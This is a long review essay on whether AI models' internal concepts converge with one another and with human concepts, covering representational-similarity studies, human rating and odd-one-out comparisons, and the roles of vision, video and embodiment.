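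Coarse agreement is roughly what the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict. Temperature, for example, is a good summary because it leaves out the individual molecules, and two learners could share it while keeping quite different records of everything else. But coarse agreement has other explanations, one of which doesn't involve understanding the world correctly.

### Agreement on wrong answers

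If models become alike because they are getting reality right, they should be most alike when they succeed. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and found the opposite in its main analysis of 14 models. The average CKA similarity score was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems. The researchers suggest that models spread their attention more widely over a hard question, which makes their internal states more uniform.

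These scores are not calibrated, and each group had only about 200 problems, so chance probably inflates them. In the same study, networks with random, untrained connections scored 0.864 with one another, while trained networks scored 0.612, so a high similarity score doesn't mean that the models have understood anything. The comparison between hard and easy problems is safer, since the two groups were of similar size and the same models were tested on both.

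Mathematics was the exception, with a score of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones, as one would expect from the Platonic hypothesis. Usama and Chang suggest, but have not tested, that this is because arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. If so, a subject might force learners towards the same abstractions only to the extent that it limits the number of correct methods.

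Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a related philosophical objection, drawing on a puzzle from Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state becomes active both when a system sees a dog and when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs, in which case the horse caused an error, or it might represent dogs-or-badly-lit-horses, in which case there was no error. Measures of similarity cannot decide between these readings, because two models could match perfectly on either one. Landau and Keren think that what a state represents depends on what the system uses it for, so researchers should examine what shared states do when a model performs a task.

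*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across different kinds of data, but finds no good reason for the Platonic conclusion. In Huh's account, reality is a set of events with certain probabilities. Since this is not a representation, it is unclear how representations could converge on it.

Both criticisms count against the claim that models are converging on reality. They are weaker against the claim that capable learners reach the same abstractions, which could be true even if nobody could explain what gives those abstractions their content. But learners can also share an abstraction because they made the same mistake or learned from the same source.

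### The world or the human record?

People choose what to photograph and how to frame it, and other people write the captions. A vision model and a language model might therefore agree because both have learned what people pay attention to. *An Ontology of Representations* (2026), a critique of both hypotheses, argues that current systems are converging on "the statistical signature of the human-scale world", filtered through human instruments and theories.

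Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether sharing data or tasks makes models represent things more similarly. They trained pairs of small models on sets of examples that overlapped by a chosen amount, and in nearly every case more overlap made the models more alike. They then gave both models in a pair the same images of coloured shapes and digits but varied the labels. In the first pairs, one model learned to name shapes and the other digits. In the last, both had to name shape, digit and colour. The models became more alike as their tasks overlapped more. Overlapping data and overlapping tasks together had the strongest effect.

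The effect of tasks supports Huh and colleagues, who had argued that fewer representations will work for a network that must perform many tasks. The effect of data supports their critics, since many large language models train on the same archives of web pages. Neither result shows how much of the agreement between large models comes from tasks and how much from data.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, also found that language models and text-embedding models (which turn passages into vectors) agree more about common words than about rare ones. The pattern fits ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a word four times as common would have about half the error. How closely models agree about a thing therefore depends partly on how often people use the word for it. But this explanation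 also assumes that the models are estimating something, which Bangachev and colleagues propose is the pattern of which objects have which attributes. In their account, objects that share many attributes end up close together in any good model, but the overall distances differ because each model weights the attributes differently.

One way to reduce the influence of human data is to train models on how things move. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated settings, including a maze, a block to push and a rope. Each network received its images through a different pretrained vision model. As the networks learned to predict, those with transformer-based vision models generally developed more similar representations, while the one with ResNet, an older design, stayed different. The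 ResNet network also performed worse in most of the settings, so it might not have been capable enough to converge. But in the maze it succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts, slightly more than three of the networks that had converged, so in that setting at least, a reasonably capable learner formed different representations.

Even this study does not rule out human influence, because the vision models had learned from photographs that people took. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess without human games and still came to represent many human chess concepts, but people invented the rules of chess.

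Wentworth proposes training networks of several designs on data from physical systems and looking for what they all represent. To test whether shared concepts come from the world or from the human record, the experiment would also need data that nobody had selected or described, and concepts for which the two explanations predict different results. Weather would be a suitable subject. One group of models could learn to predict raw readings of pressure, temperature, humidity and wind, with each model using different stations. Another group could learn only from what people have written about the weather. A cold front is a good candidate for a natural latent because it changes many readings over a wide area. "Mild" describes the conditions in which a human body is comfortable, and no physical change in the air marks the limits of that range.

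If the world favours certain abstractions, both groups should represent fronts, but only the models trained on text should make much use of the concept "mild". If agreement comes mainly from shared human data, the text models should agree with one another about both concepts, while the models trained on readings should categorise the weather differently. The researchers would also have to vary the instruments, because people decide what instruments measure and how often. A model that received only monthly averages could not detect individual fronts, however capable it was.

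## How closely do the concepts of language models match human ones?

Models can resemble one another and still differ from people, so the inheritance claim has to be tested by comparing their concepts directly with human ones. Psychologists often study a concept by asking people to rate it, pick the odd one out of several things, or list what comes to mind. Researchers have now given all of these tasks to language models. The models' answers match people's closely on some tasks and poorly on others, even for the same model.

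### Rating words

Xu and colleagues took their human ratings from two existing collections. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words on properties such as pleasantness, size and how easily the word calls up a picture. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience things through the five familiar senses, through sensation inside the body, and through actions with five parts of the body. The study's pool consists of the about 4,442 words that appear in both collections.

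The researchers gave nearly the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand and arm.

People also disagree with one another, so the researchers then asked whether a model was as close to an individual person as another person would be. The table shows the number of properties for which they found no evidence that the model was further from a person than another person was.

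| | General properties (7) | Senses (6) | Parts of the body (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four models | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

Finding no difference does not prove that there is none, especially in a small sample. The samples were smaller for the senses and the body, with between 100 and 200 pairs of people for each property, compared with 22,730 pairs for each general property. The smaller samples should have produced more apparent matches for the senses and the body, but there were fewer.

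Matching a person's ratings as closely as another person does is also easier than it sounds. Suppose each person's ratings combine a shared opinion with individual quirks, and any two people's ratings correlate at *r*. A rater who gave exactly the shared opinion would then correlate with each person at √*r*. If *r* is 0.5, that correlation is about 0.71. A model that has learned from millions of writers may come close to the shared opinion, and on six of the seven general properties GPT-4 was closer to individual people than they were to one another. A model can therefore meet this standard and still miss part of what people agree on.

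When the researchers compared whole patterns of distances between words, agreement between OpenAI's models and humans was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for the senses than for the general properties, but about 0.2 lower for bodily action. For Google's models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both. The weak result for bodily action is therefore more consistent across the two companies' models than the weak result for the senses.

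Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the low agreement between models and people on movement. People may seldom describe their movements, so text contains little about them, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Only the second implies a limit that better text could not remove.

### What a rating measures

The Lancaster norms include people's ratings of how much they experience something by smelling it. When the researchers put the same question to the models, the replies stated that the models had no body and could not experience anything. The researchers therefore changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience", so the study compared people's reports of their own experience with the models' predictions of those reports.

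The ratings therefore measure a model's knowledge about human experience. A perfect score for smell would not show that the model experiences anything like smelling. A poor score means that the model cannot predict how strongly people associate a word with smell, or that it has interpreted the question differently.

The study also compared the models with people on other collections of ratings that cover similar properties, and some of the results suggest that the wording of the questions matters. GPT-4's agreement with people was 0.88 on ratings of grasping, well above its 0.66 for actions with the hand and arm. The two questions differ, since people's own answers to them correlate at only 0.55, but GPT-4 evidently had a good deal of information about what people do with their hands. Gemini's agreement with people on how exciting or calming words are fell from 0.66 on the Glasgow norms to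 0.15 on another collection that asked about the same property.

The pattern also hardly changed when the researchers controlled for how concrete the words were, so concreteness seems to explain little of the difficulty with the senses and the body.

The age of the models is a more serious limitation. The team collected the OpenAI ratings in May and June 2023, and AI companies have replaced those models several times since. DeepSeek-V3, a later model, did about as well as GPT-4. The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is an experiment in *The Grounding Gap*, from May 2026, in which 21 models rated 751 English nouns. They rated each noun from 1 to 7 on properties including colour, taste and smell, touch, visual form, sound, emotion and the rater's own movement. The words and questions differ from those of 2023, so the scores are not directly comparable.

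| | Five sensory properties | Movement | Average of all 14 properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall average, 0.76. The paper estimates the ceiling, the highest score that the variation among people allows, at 0.89 in its main text and 0.78 in an appendix. The best model is therefore either somewhat short of the ceiling or almost at it.

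The largest models agreed very well with people about the senses, though none of them can smell or taste anything. Within the Gemma family, agreement rose from below zero to 0.70 as the models grew. Since the shortfall disappeared with size and training, the low sensory scores of 2023 now look mostly like a limitation of those models rather than a cap on how closely language models can match people.

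On movement, by contrast, larger models did not do reliably better. A lack of knowledge does not easily explain the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12, while Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model from the same company, scored 0.69. The larger model is unlikely to know so much less about which things people associate with moving. It may have interpreted the question differently, perhaps as asking whether the thing itself moves. The experiment also had only one question about movement, compared with five about the senses. Two studies have now found low agreement about movement, but neither shows how much of it comes from missing knowledge.

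### Did training on pictures help?

Xu and colleagues tested whether training on images as well as text brings a model's concepts closer to human ones. They compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on both, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text. If images help, the improvement should be greatest for properties related to vision.

The researchers measured how closely each property correlates with vision in the human ratings. Words that people experience strongly through sight also tend to be easy to picture (a correlation of 0.69), but ratings for sight are almost unrelated to those for taste (0.01) or movements of the torso (0.02). The researchers then calculated how much more closely GPT-4 agreed with people than GPT-3.5 did on each property. The strength of a property's correlation with vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in these improvements, compared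 with 26 per cent for Gemini and PaLM. GPT-4 also improved on touch, perhaps because much of what a hand can feel about an object, such as its shape, is also visible.

The pattern is consistent with pictures helping, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published enough about their training to separate the causes. The researchers present this part of the study as a pilot. More recent results do not support a simple benefit from pictures. In *The Grounding Gap*, Alibaba's text-only model Qwen3 8B scored 0.81 on the sensory properties, while Qwen3-VL 8B, which is the same size but also trained on images, scored 0.30.

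*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 openly available models with people. Models trained on images were no closer to people than text-only ones, and were slightly further away after the researchers controlled for other differences between models. Few of the 77 were trained on images, so this is weak evidence that image training does harm, but it gives no sign of a large benefit. The study also used people's and models' judgments of how similar whole objects are, not ratings.

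### Choosing the odd one out

A rating task specifies which property the participant should consider. In an odd-one-out task, the participant sees three things, such as a rose, a daffodil and a fire engine, and says which is least like the others. The instructions don't name a property such as colour or use, so the choices reveal which properties the participant relies on.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) used 1,854 everyday objects, which can form about 1.06 billion sets of three. Earlier, 12,340 people had judged about 4.7 million of these sets. The researchers gave the same sets to two models. GPT-3.5 received the objects' names and dictionary-style descriptions, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs.

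They then looked for a small number of dimensions that would explain the choices. Each object *i* gets a vector *x*ᵢ of weights, none of them negative, that say how strongly each dimension applies to it. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their vectors. The probability that someone treats *i* and *j* as the matching pair, and *k* as the odd one out, is

P(*i*, *j*) = e^(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) / (e^(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) + e^(*x*ᵢ·*x*ₖ) + e^(*x*ⱼ·*x*ₖ))

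A computer adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The following weights are invented.

| | Plant | Red | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Daffodil | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |

The dot product is 2.25 for the rose and the daffodil, 1.5 for the rose and the fire engine, and 0 for the daffodil and the fire engine. The formula gives a 63 per cent chance of choosing the fire engine as the odd one out, and a 30 per cent chance of choosing the daffodil because the rose and the fire engine are both red. Without the "red" column, the chance of choosing the fire engine rises to 83 per cent. Ignoring colour would therefore change someone's choices predictably, even if they knew that fire engines are red.

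The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model to match an earlier analysis of human choices, so the equal totals are not a finding. Of these, 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's correlated with a human dimension at above 0.4. People and both models had dimensions for animals, food, transport and electronics. Only people had clear dimensions for red, white and black, and for shapes such as tubes. The models had finer categories where people had broad ones, separating livestock from wild animals, for example, or frozen treats from hot drinks.

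The materials explain only part of the difference in colour. People saw a photograph of a particular object, while GPT-3.5 received a general description that might not mention its colour. Giving a model descriptions of the actual photographs brought its choices closer to people's. But Gemini received the photographs themselves and still had no dimension for red or black.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap when they examined a text-only model's internal states instead of asking it questions. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, they gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions of objects, after a few examples of descriptions matched with the right words, and recorded its state just before it named each object. For each set of three objects, they predicted that people would pair the two with the most similar states. These predictions matched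 52 per cent of people's choices. Guessing would match 33 per cent, and because people disagree with one another, no method could match more than about 68 per cent. The predictions were therefore a little over halfway between guessing and the best possible result. They were least accurate for sets where people had relied mainly on colour or texture.

The same states matched human judgments better when the researchers tested one property at a time. They tested 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals and speed, and looked for a direction in the model's states that put the objects in order. The resulting order correlated with human ratings at above 0.5 in 48 of the 52 cases, and the median correlation was 0.82. So a model can contain a lot of information about a property without weighting it as people do when they judge overall similarity.

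A model may have the concept "red" even if a "red" dimension is missing, just as some blind people know an object's colour but give it little weight.

### How the question changes the score

Odd-one-out scores also depend heavily on whether a model is allowed to think before answering. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) used photographs to test three sizes of Qwen3-VL on more than 450,000 sets from the same collection of human choices.

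| | Agreement when answering at once | Agreement after reasoning in words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 41% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 40% | 52% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 37% | 55% |

The largest model went from worst to best when the prompt changed. Its score of 37 per cent with the first prompt was close to guessing, and anyone who had used only that prompt would have concluded that the model hardly shared human judgments of similarity. The difference between prompts was several times the difference between models, so researchers cannot safely compare scores from studies that used different prompts.

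Telling the models which dimension had probably decided the human choice helped less than training them further. When the smallest model was told the dimension, its agreement with people fell from 53 to 49 per cent. Training the models on human choices, together with written reasons based on the human dimensions, raised agreement to 56 or 57 per cent. This suggests that part of the gap comes from how much weight a model gives to different properties, and that developers can adjust this without giving the model a body. But even the trained models stayed more than ten points below the ceiling of about 69 per cent.

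Training to follow instructions has a similar effect. In the survey by Studdiford and colleagues, each model answered 35,000 questions of the form "which is more similar to a lion, a banjo or a car?", drawn from 128 objects. Whether a model had been trained to follow instructions was the best predictor of its agreement with people, better than its size. Such training might bring a model's concepts closer to human ones, or it might just help the model do what the question asks. A test that relies on questions cannot easily separate the two.

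General ability does not guarantee a close match with human concepts. Models with higher scores on broad tests of knowledge and reasoning usually agreed more with people's judgments of similarity, but GPT-5.4, included for comparison, agreed less than some open models with much lower test scores. FastText, a simple system that gives each word a single fixed vector, agreed notably well for its size. Past a certain point, greater capability does not seem to make a model's similarity judgments more like people's. This complicates using similarity to people as a measure of how good a concept is.

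### Listing what comes to mind

The gap between models and people is widest when the task doesn't specify a property or offer a choice of answers. *The Grounding Gap* repeated two experiments in which people read a word and write down the properties, situations or associations that occur to them. In the first, each person or model gave four responses to abstract nouns such as "justice". A separate model then sorted the responses into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and verbal associations.

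The score compares people and models word by word. For each word, the researchers calculated what share of the responses fell into each category, then correlated the human shares with the model's across all 293 words. A model that mentioned feelings as often as people did, but for "tax" instead of "grief", would get a low score.

No model scored above 0.37. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.26. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. They gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned feelings and other internal states less often. This fits Barsalou's view that abstract concepts are partly about events in the mind.

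Using a model to sort the responses does not seem to have distorted the result. When the researchers sorted the answers of three leading models by hand, the average score changed by only 0.014. In the first experiment, people responded to German words while the models read English translations, which could have lowered agreement somewhat. But the second experiment, with different words and categories, gave similar results, and its best model scored 0.36 on abstract words.

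The comparison with people needs more care. The paper gives human agreement as above 0.9, but that figure is for the averages of two whole panels of people, and individuals agree much less. The researchers used the Spearman–Brown formula, which relates the two. If two individuals correlate at *r*₁, then the averages of two panels of *N* people correlate at

*r*_N = *N r*₁ / (1 + (*N* − 1) *r*₁)

In the second experiment, about 30 people responded to each word and *r*_N was 0.91. Solving for *r*₁ gives about 0.25. One person's responses would correlate with the panel's average at √(0.25 × 0.91), or about 0.48. The best model's correlation of 0.36 is closer to 0.48 than to 0.91.

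The gap remains even so, because the researchers averaged ten runs of each model, which removes much of the random variation. By the same formula, the average of ten people would correlate with the panel at about 0.84. The models' answers therefore differ consistently from people's, beyond the noise expected from a few responses.

The evidence is less clear for the paper's claim that the gap concerns abstract concepts in particular. The second experiment also included 119 concrete words, on which the models scored between 0.29 and 0.53, better than on abstract words but still far below human panels. Some of the gap between models and humans may come from how models respond when asked to list properties of any word, abstract or concrete.

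A person who reads "justice" may remember being treated unfairly at school, while a model given the same instructions may produce something more like an encyclopedia entry, because that is how people usually write when they list the properties of justice. The models that gave too few responses about feelings could still rate how strongly words relate to emotion, and their ratings were similar to people's. Asking the models to predict what people would list might therefore narrow the gap, just as asking about "human beings" made it possible for models to answer the Lancaster questions.

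The models' internal states also provide some evidence. The researchers studied two of the smaller Gemma models using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal states down into features that are easier to interpret. For most of the properties in the rating experiment, they found a feature whose strength correlated with human ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8, including for sensory properties that the models were poor at rating. These correlations are inflated because the researchers picked the best match from many candidates. But when they artificially strengthened a feature connected with social life, the share of social responses rose by about 15 percentage points, so that feature does affect what the model writes.

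These results give the inheritance claim mixed support. As the claim predicts, the models contain at least some of the information about feelings and the senses. But people use this information without prompting when they think about an abstract word, and the models mostly do not. A list of associations cannot show whether that makes a model's concept of justice worse. An abstract concept as good as a human's has to support the same inferences, and a model that listed only "court", "law" and "equality" could still judge correctly whether a punishment was unjust.

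### Does a model have one concept or several?

If the match between models and people depends so much on the task, a model's answers may not all come from the same concept. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tested this with 30 words, half for tools and half for reptiles and amphibians. They estimated how similar these things are in three ways: from lists of features, from choices about which of two things is more like a third, and from direct ratings of each pair.

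For the human answers, Dutch speakers in Belgium had listed the features, and Americans had made the other judgments in English about two decades later. The arrangements still agreed closely. On a scale where 1 means the distances in one arrangement fully account for those in another, the three comparisons gave 0.96, 0.84 and 0.72. People seem to use much the same concept of a crocodile however an experimenter asks about it.

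The language models, including GPT-3, compared fairly well with people on individual tasks. But the arrangements that a single model produced on different tasks agreed with one another less than the human ones did. Those models are now very old, and two kinds of object are a narrow sample. Comparing results across tasks is still useful, because a model could match people on a single task by learning how people usually answer that kind of question.

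Later work gives some reason to think that models have a more stable structure than their answers suggest. A study of LLaMA3-70B varied the number of examples that came before each description and compared the patterns of distances among the objects. The pattern after one example correlated at 0.80 with the pattern after 120 examples, and this rose to 0.97 after 24 examples. Other models whose patterns were closer to LLaMA3-70B's tended to do better on tests of language and reasoning.

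However, the same researchers point out that a model may not draw on these stable internal representations when it produces ordinary text. In the odd-one-out study, Du and colleagues compared the similarities implied by a small Llama 3.1 model's choices with the similarities among its internal states, and found a correlation of only 0.55. Questioning a model and measuring its internal states can therefore give different estimates of the same concept, and neither is clearly the model's real one. A better test would give the model one new fact, such as that an unfamiliar animal is a reptile, and check whether its ratings, comparisons and lists change in ways consistent with one another.

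## Does adding vision, action or a robot body help?

A body gives a person senses, the power to act, and needs such as food and warmth. Engineers can give these to an artificial system one at a time. A model trained on video has something like sight but cannot move anything, a program that plays a computer game can act without limbs, and a simulated creature can run low on energy without a stomach. Researchers cannot separate the three as cleanly in people, since even someone born blind or without arms can act and gets hungry.

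### How much does a child see?

The best-known argument for giving AI models more senses comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A large language model of the time trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes per token, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁵ bytes, some fifty times as much as the model. LeCun concluded that most of what people know comes from observing the world and interacting with it.

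LeCun has since changed his numbers but not his conclusion. In 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he put both the text and the child's visual data at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. The child's total fell because he now assumes the optic nerve carries much less data per second, about one megabyte in the version quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*.

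The comparison is easy to redo. Sixteen thousand hours is 5.76 × 10⁷ seconds, so the child's total is that number times the rate in bytes per second. Published estimates of the rate vary enormously:

- Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, multiply a million nerve fibres by 50 spikes a second and 2 bits a spike, which gives an upper limit of 100 million bits a second for one eye.
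- Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated 875,000 bits a second for about 100,000 cells. A human retina has about ten times as many cells.
- *The restless brain* gives about a million bits a second leaving the retina, of which only 10,000 reach the input layer of the visual cortex.

Zheng and Meister also estimate that people use only about 10 bits a second of all this to guide what they do. A fast typist, for example, copies two words a second. A word has about five characters, and each character contains only about one bit of information because English is predictable, so the typist handles about 10 bits a second.

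| Estimate | Bytes per second | Bytes by age four | Compared with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's figure of 2024 | 20 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 58 times as much |
| Upper limit for the optic nerve (Zheng and Meister) | 12.5 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁴ | 36 times as much |
| Scaled up from guinea pigs (Koch and colleagues) | 1.1 million | 6.3 × 10¹³ | 3 times as much |
| Leaving the retina (*The restless brain*) | 125,000 | 7.2 × 10¹² | About a third |
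| Reaching the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 1,250 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1/280 |
| Guiding behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 1.25 | 7.2 × 10⁷ | 1/280,000 |

Whether the child or the model has more data therefore depends on where one chooses to measure. Text is also redundant, but much less so. At about four characters per token and one bit per character, 10¹³ tokens hold 5 × 10¹² bytes, a quarter of LeCun's original figure.

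The eye can receive far more data than a learner takes from it. Zheng and Meister illustrate this with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. Lines in the natural world run at every angle across 180 degrees, while the kittens saw only a range of about 40. Even if their brains adapted perfectly to that range, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But this example covers only one simple statistic, and learning how cloth, water and other cats behave must take more than 2 bits. The figure of 10 bits a second also comes mostly from tasks that people do deliberately, so it may be too low for what a child picks up by looking around.

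In the 2024 interview, Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of it holds more than a byte of vision. LeCun replied that language describes the world only approximately, and that people who build something or pick something up rely on mental models that have little to do with words. That argument is better than the comparison of bytes and doesn't depend on it. The question is which kinds of information text leaves out, such as the pressure of fingers on an egg.

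The abilities of blind people are strong evidence against the idea that the volume of sensory data determines the quality of concepts. In a comment on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, the researcher Steven Byrnes estimates that more than 99 per cent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, though he says he has not checked the figure. Yet people born blind, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant.

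Children learn from far less language than language models do. Frank (2023) estimates that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words, and the 10¹³ tokens in LeCun's comparison are more than 160,000 times as many. Sight cannot explain the whole difference, because blind children also learn to talk. Touch, action, conversation with people who respond, and evolved brain structure could all contribute.

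### Training on what a child saw

Researchers have also tested the value of a child's experience by training models on it. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues published a model that learned from 61 hours of video, recorded by a head camera that one child wore from time to time between the ages of six months and two years. The video covered about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours in that period. One network turned each video frame into a vector, and another did the same for what an adult was saying at the time. Training moved the vectors of matching frames and utterances closer together and pushed mismatched ones apart.

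The researchers then gave the model a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's own videos. It picked the right frame 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 67 per cent. On clean object photographs from other sources, the child's model scored only 35 per cent.

So a simple learner can match some nouns to things from a small part of a child's experience, though the resulting concepts barely extend to new examples. The model had no body, but it benefited a good deal from the child's. The child turned towards interesting things and picked them up, and adults talked about what the child was doing, which shaped the data the model learned from.

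Later in 2024, Bria Long, Michael Frank and colleagues released BabyView, a collection of 493 more hours of video filmed from the viewpoint of children aged six months to five years. Models trained on it improved as the amount of data grew. With the learning methods of the time, though, they still did worse than models trained on collections that people had selected, especially in vision, where those collections were photographs.

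LeCun would blame the methods. A model that tries to predict a video pixel by pixel has to guess details that nobody could know, such as the pattern on a sofa that is about to come into view. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the scene instead. An encoder *E* turns a video clip into a vector. A predictor *P* receives the vector of a partly hidden clip *x* and tries to produce the vector of the complete clip *y*, so training reduces

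‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *E*(*y*)‖²

An encoder could reduce this error to zero by giving every clip the same vector, so the designers have to add something to prevent that. Apart from that constraint, the encoder can leave out the sofa's pattern and still record that there is a sofa.

Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues tested such a model in 2025 with a method that psychologists use on babies. They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, such as one where an object vanishes while behind a screen. If the model has learned that hidden objects continue to exist, its prediction error should be larger for the impossible video. On one standard set of videos, it was larger in 98 per cent of pairs. Even models trained on just a week of video beat chance, but models that predicted pixels and the multimodal language models of the time scored much closer to chance.

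This is the clearest evidence that a new kind of training data can improve a concept and not only a skill. Training on pictures had at best an uncertain benefit in Xu and colleagues' word ratings and in later comparisons, but training on video produced something like the concept of a lasting object. The model learned this by watching, without acting on anything. Its concept is still much more limited than a toddler's, since a toddler also uses the concept to look for a missing toy.

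### Seeing a person in a dozen dots

A point-light display shows a moving person only as a dozen or so dots on the joints, yet people recognise the figure at once. In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025; published in *Neuron* in April 2026), Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues gave several models one still frame from such a display. An early version of Gemini 2.0 described the figure as a constellation. Later versions did much better, but all the models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed when the picture was turned by 20 degrees.

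*Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, tested six models on moving figures, among them GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The models had to choose the right description of an action from three options. They averaged 38 per cent on 158 clips of one person, such as someone mopping a floor, and 35 per cent on 70 clips of two people. Two human participants scored about 93 per cent. Someone guessing on 158 clips would usually score between 26 and 41 per cent, and most of the models' scores fall in that range.

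However, the models received only eight consecutive frames from each clip, at a width of 128 pixels. At 30 frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second of movement, which may not be enough to tell mopping from sweeping. Kadambi and colleagues acknowledge that such samples may contain too little information. The experiment therefore shows little about what a model could do with the whole clip. It also tested only models from 2025 or earlier.

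Kadambi and her co-authors suspect that people recognise the dots by drawing on experience of their own bodies. People born without arms had difficulty with arm movements shown this way, which gives the idea some support. But newborn babies, who have never walked, are already sensitive to these displays, and computer vision researchers have trained networks without bodies to classify actions from joint positions alone. A body is one source of the necessary knowledge, but evolution or enough recordings of other people's joints can apparently provide some of it.

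The *Neuron* paper's main contribution is to distinguish two kinds of embodiment. External embodiment is interaction with the world, for example through a real or simulated robot arm. Internal embodiment is the continuous monitoring and control of one's own state, as when a person gets cold and puts on a coat. Kadambi and colleagues argue that nearly all AI research on embodiment concerns the external kind. They also argue that signals from inside the body play a different role from the other senses. An animal can see many different scenes without harm, but its temperature and blood sugar have to stay within narrow limits, so it must act on those signals to survive.

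Internal embodiment might matter for concepts such as hunger, relief or danger, which concern what is good or bad for the one who has them. Its absence might also help explain why language models mention feelings less than people do when they list what "justice" brings to mind. But nobody had yet built internal embodiment in the biological sense into a multimodal language model, so Kadambi's team could not show that it helps. They propose tests in which a model has to keep simulated energy and temperature steady while doing another task. The nearest result they cite comes from simpler reinforcement learning agents, which helped each other only when the internal state of one affected the other. That result concerns behaviour, and an agent might share its food without having a concept of hunger.

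The proposed tests also weaken the case for a physical body. If an agent only needs a variable called "energy" that it must keep above zero, then what matters is having something at stake, and a program can have that without a body.

### What robots have learned, and from whom

Acting could teach a learner things that watching cannot. A child who sees people press a switch just before a lamp comes on doesn't know whether the switch causes the light or people have some other reason to press it when the light is due. The child can find out by pressing the switch at random times. A language model can read about experiments, but other people chose which ones to do.

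In the classic experiment on this point, published in 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein joined pairs of kittens by a pivoting beam, so that one walked about and carried the other in a small basket. Both saw much the same things. In later tests, the kittens that had walked put out their paws correctly as they approached a surface and avoided an apparent drop. The passengers did neither until they had spent some time moving freely. Action mattered a great deal for using vision to guide movement, but the experiment did not test whether the passengers had poorer concepts of the things they saw.

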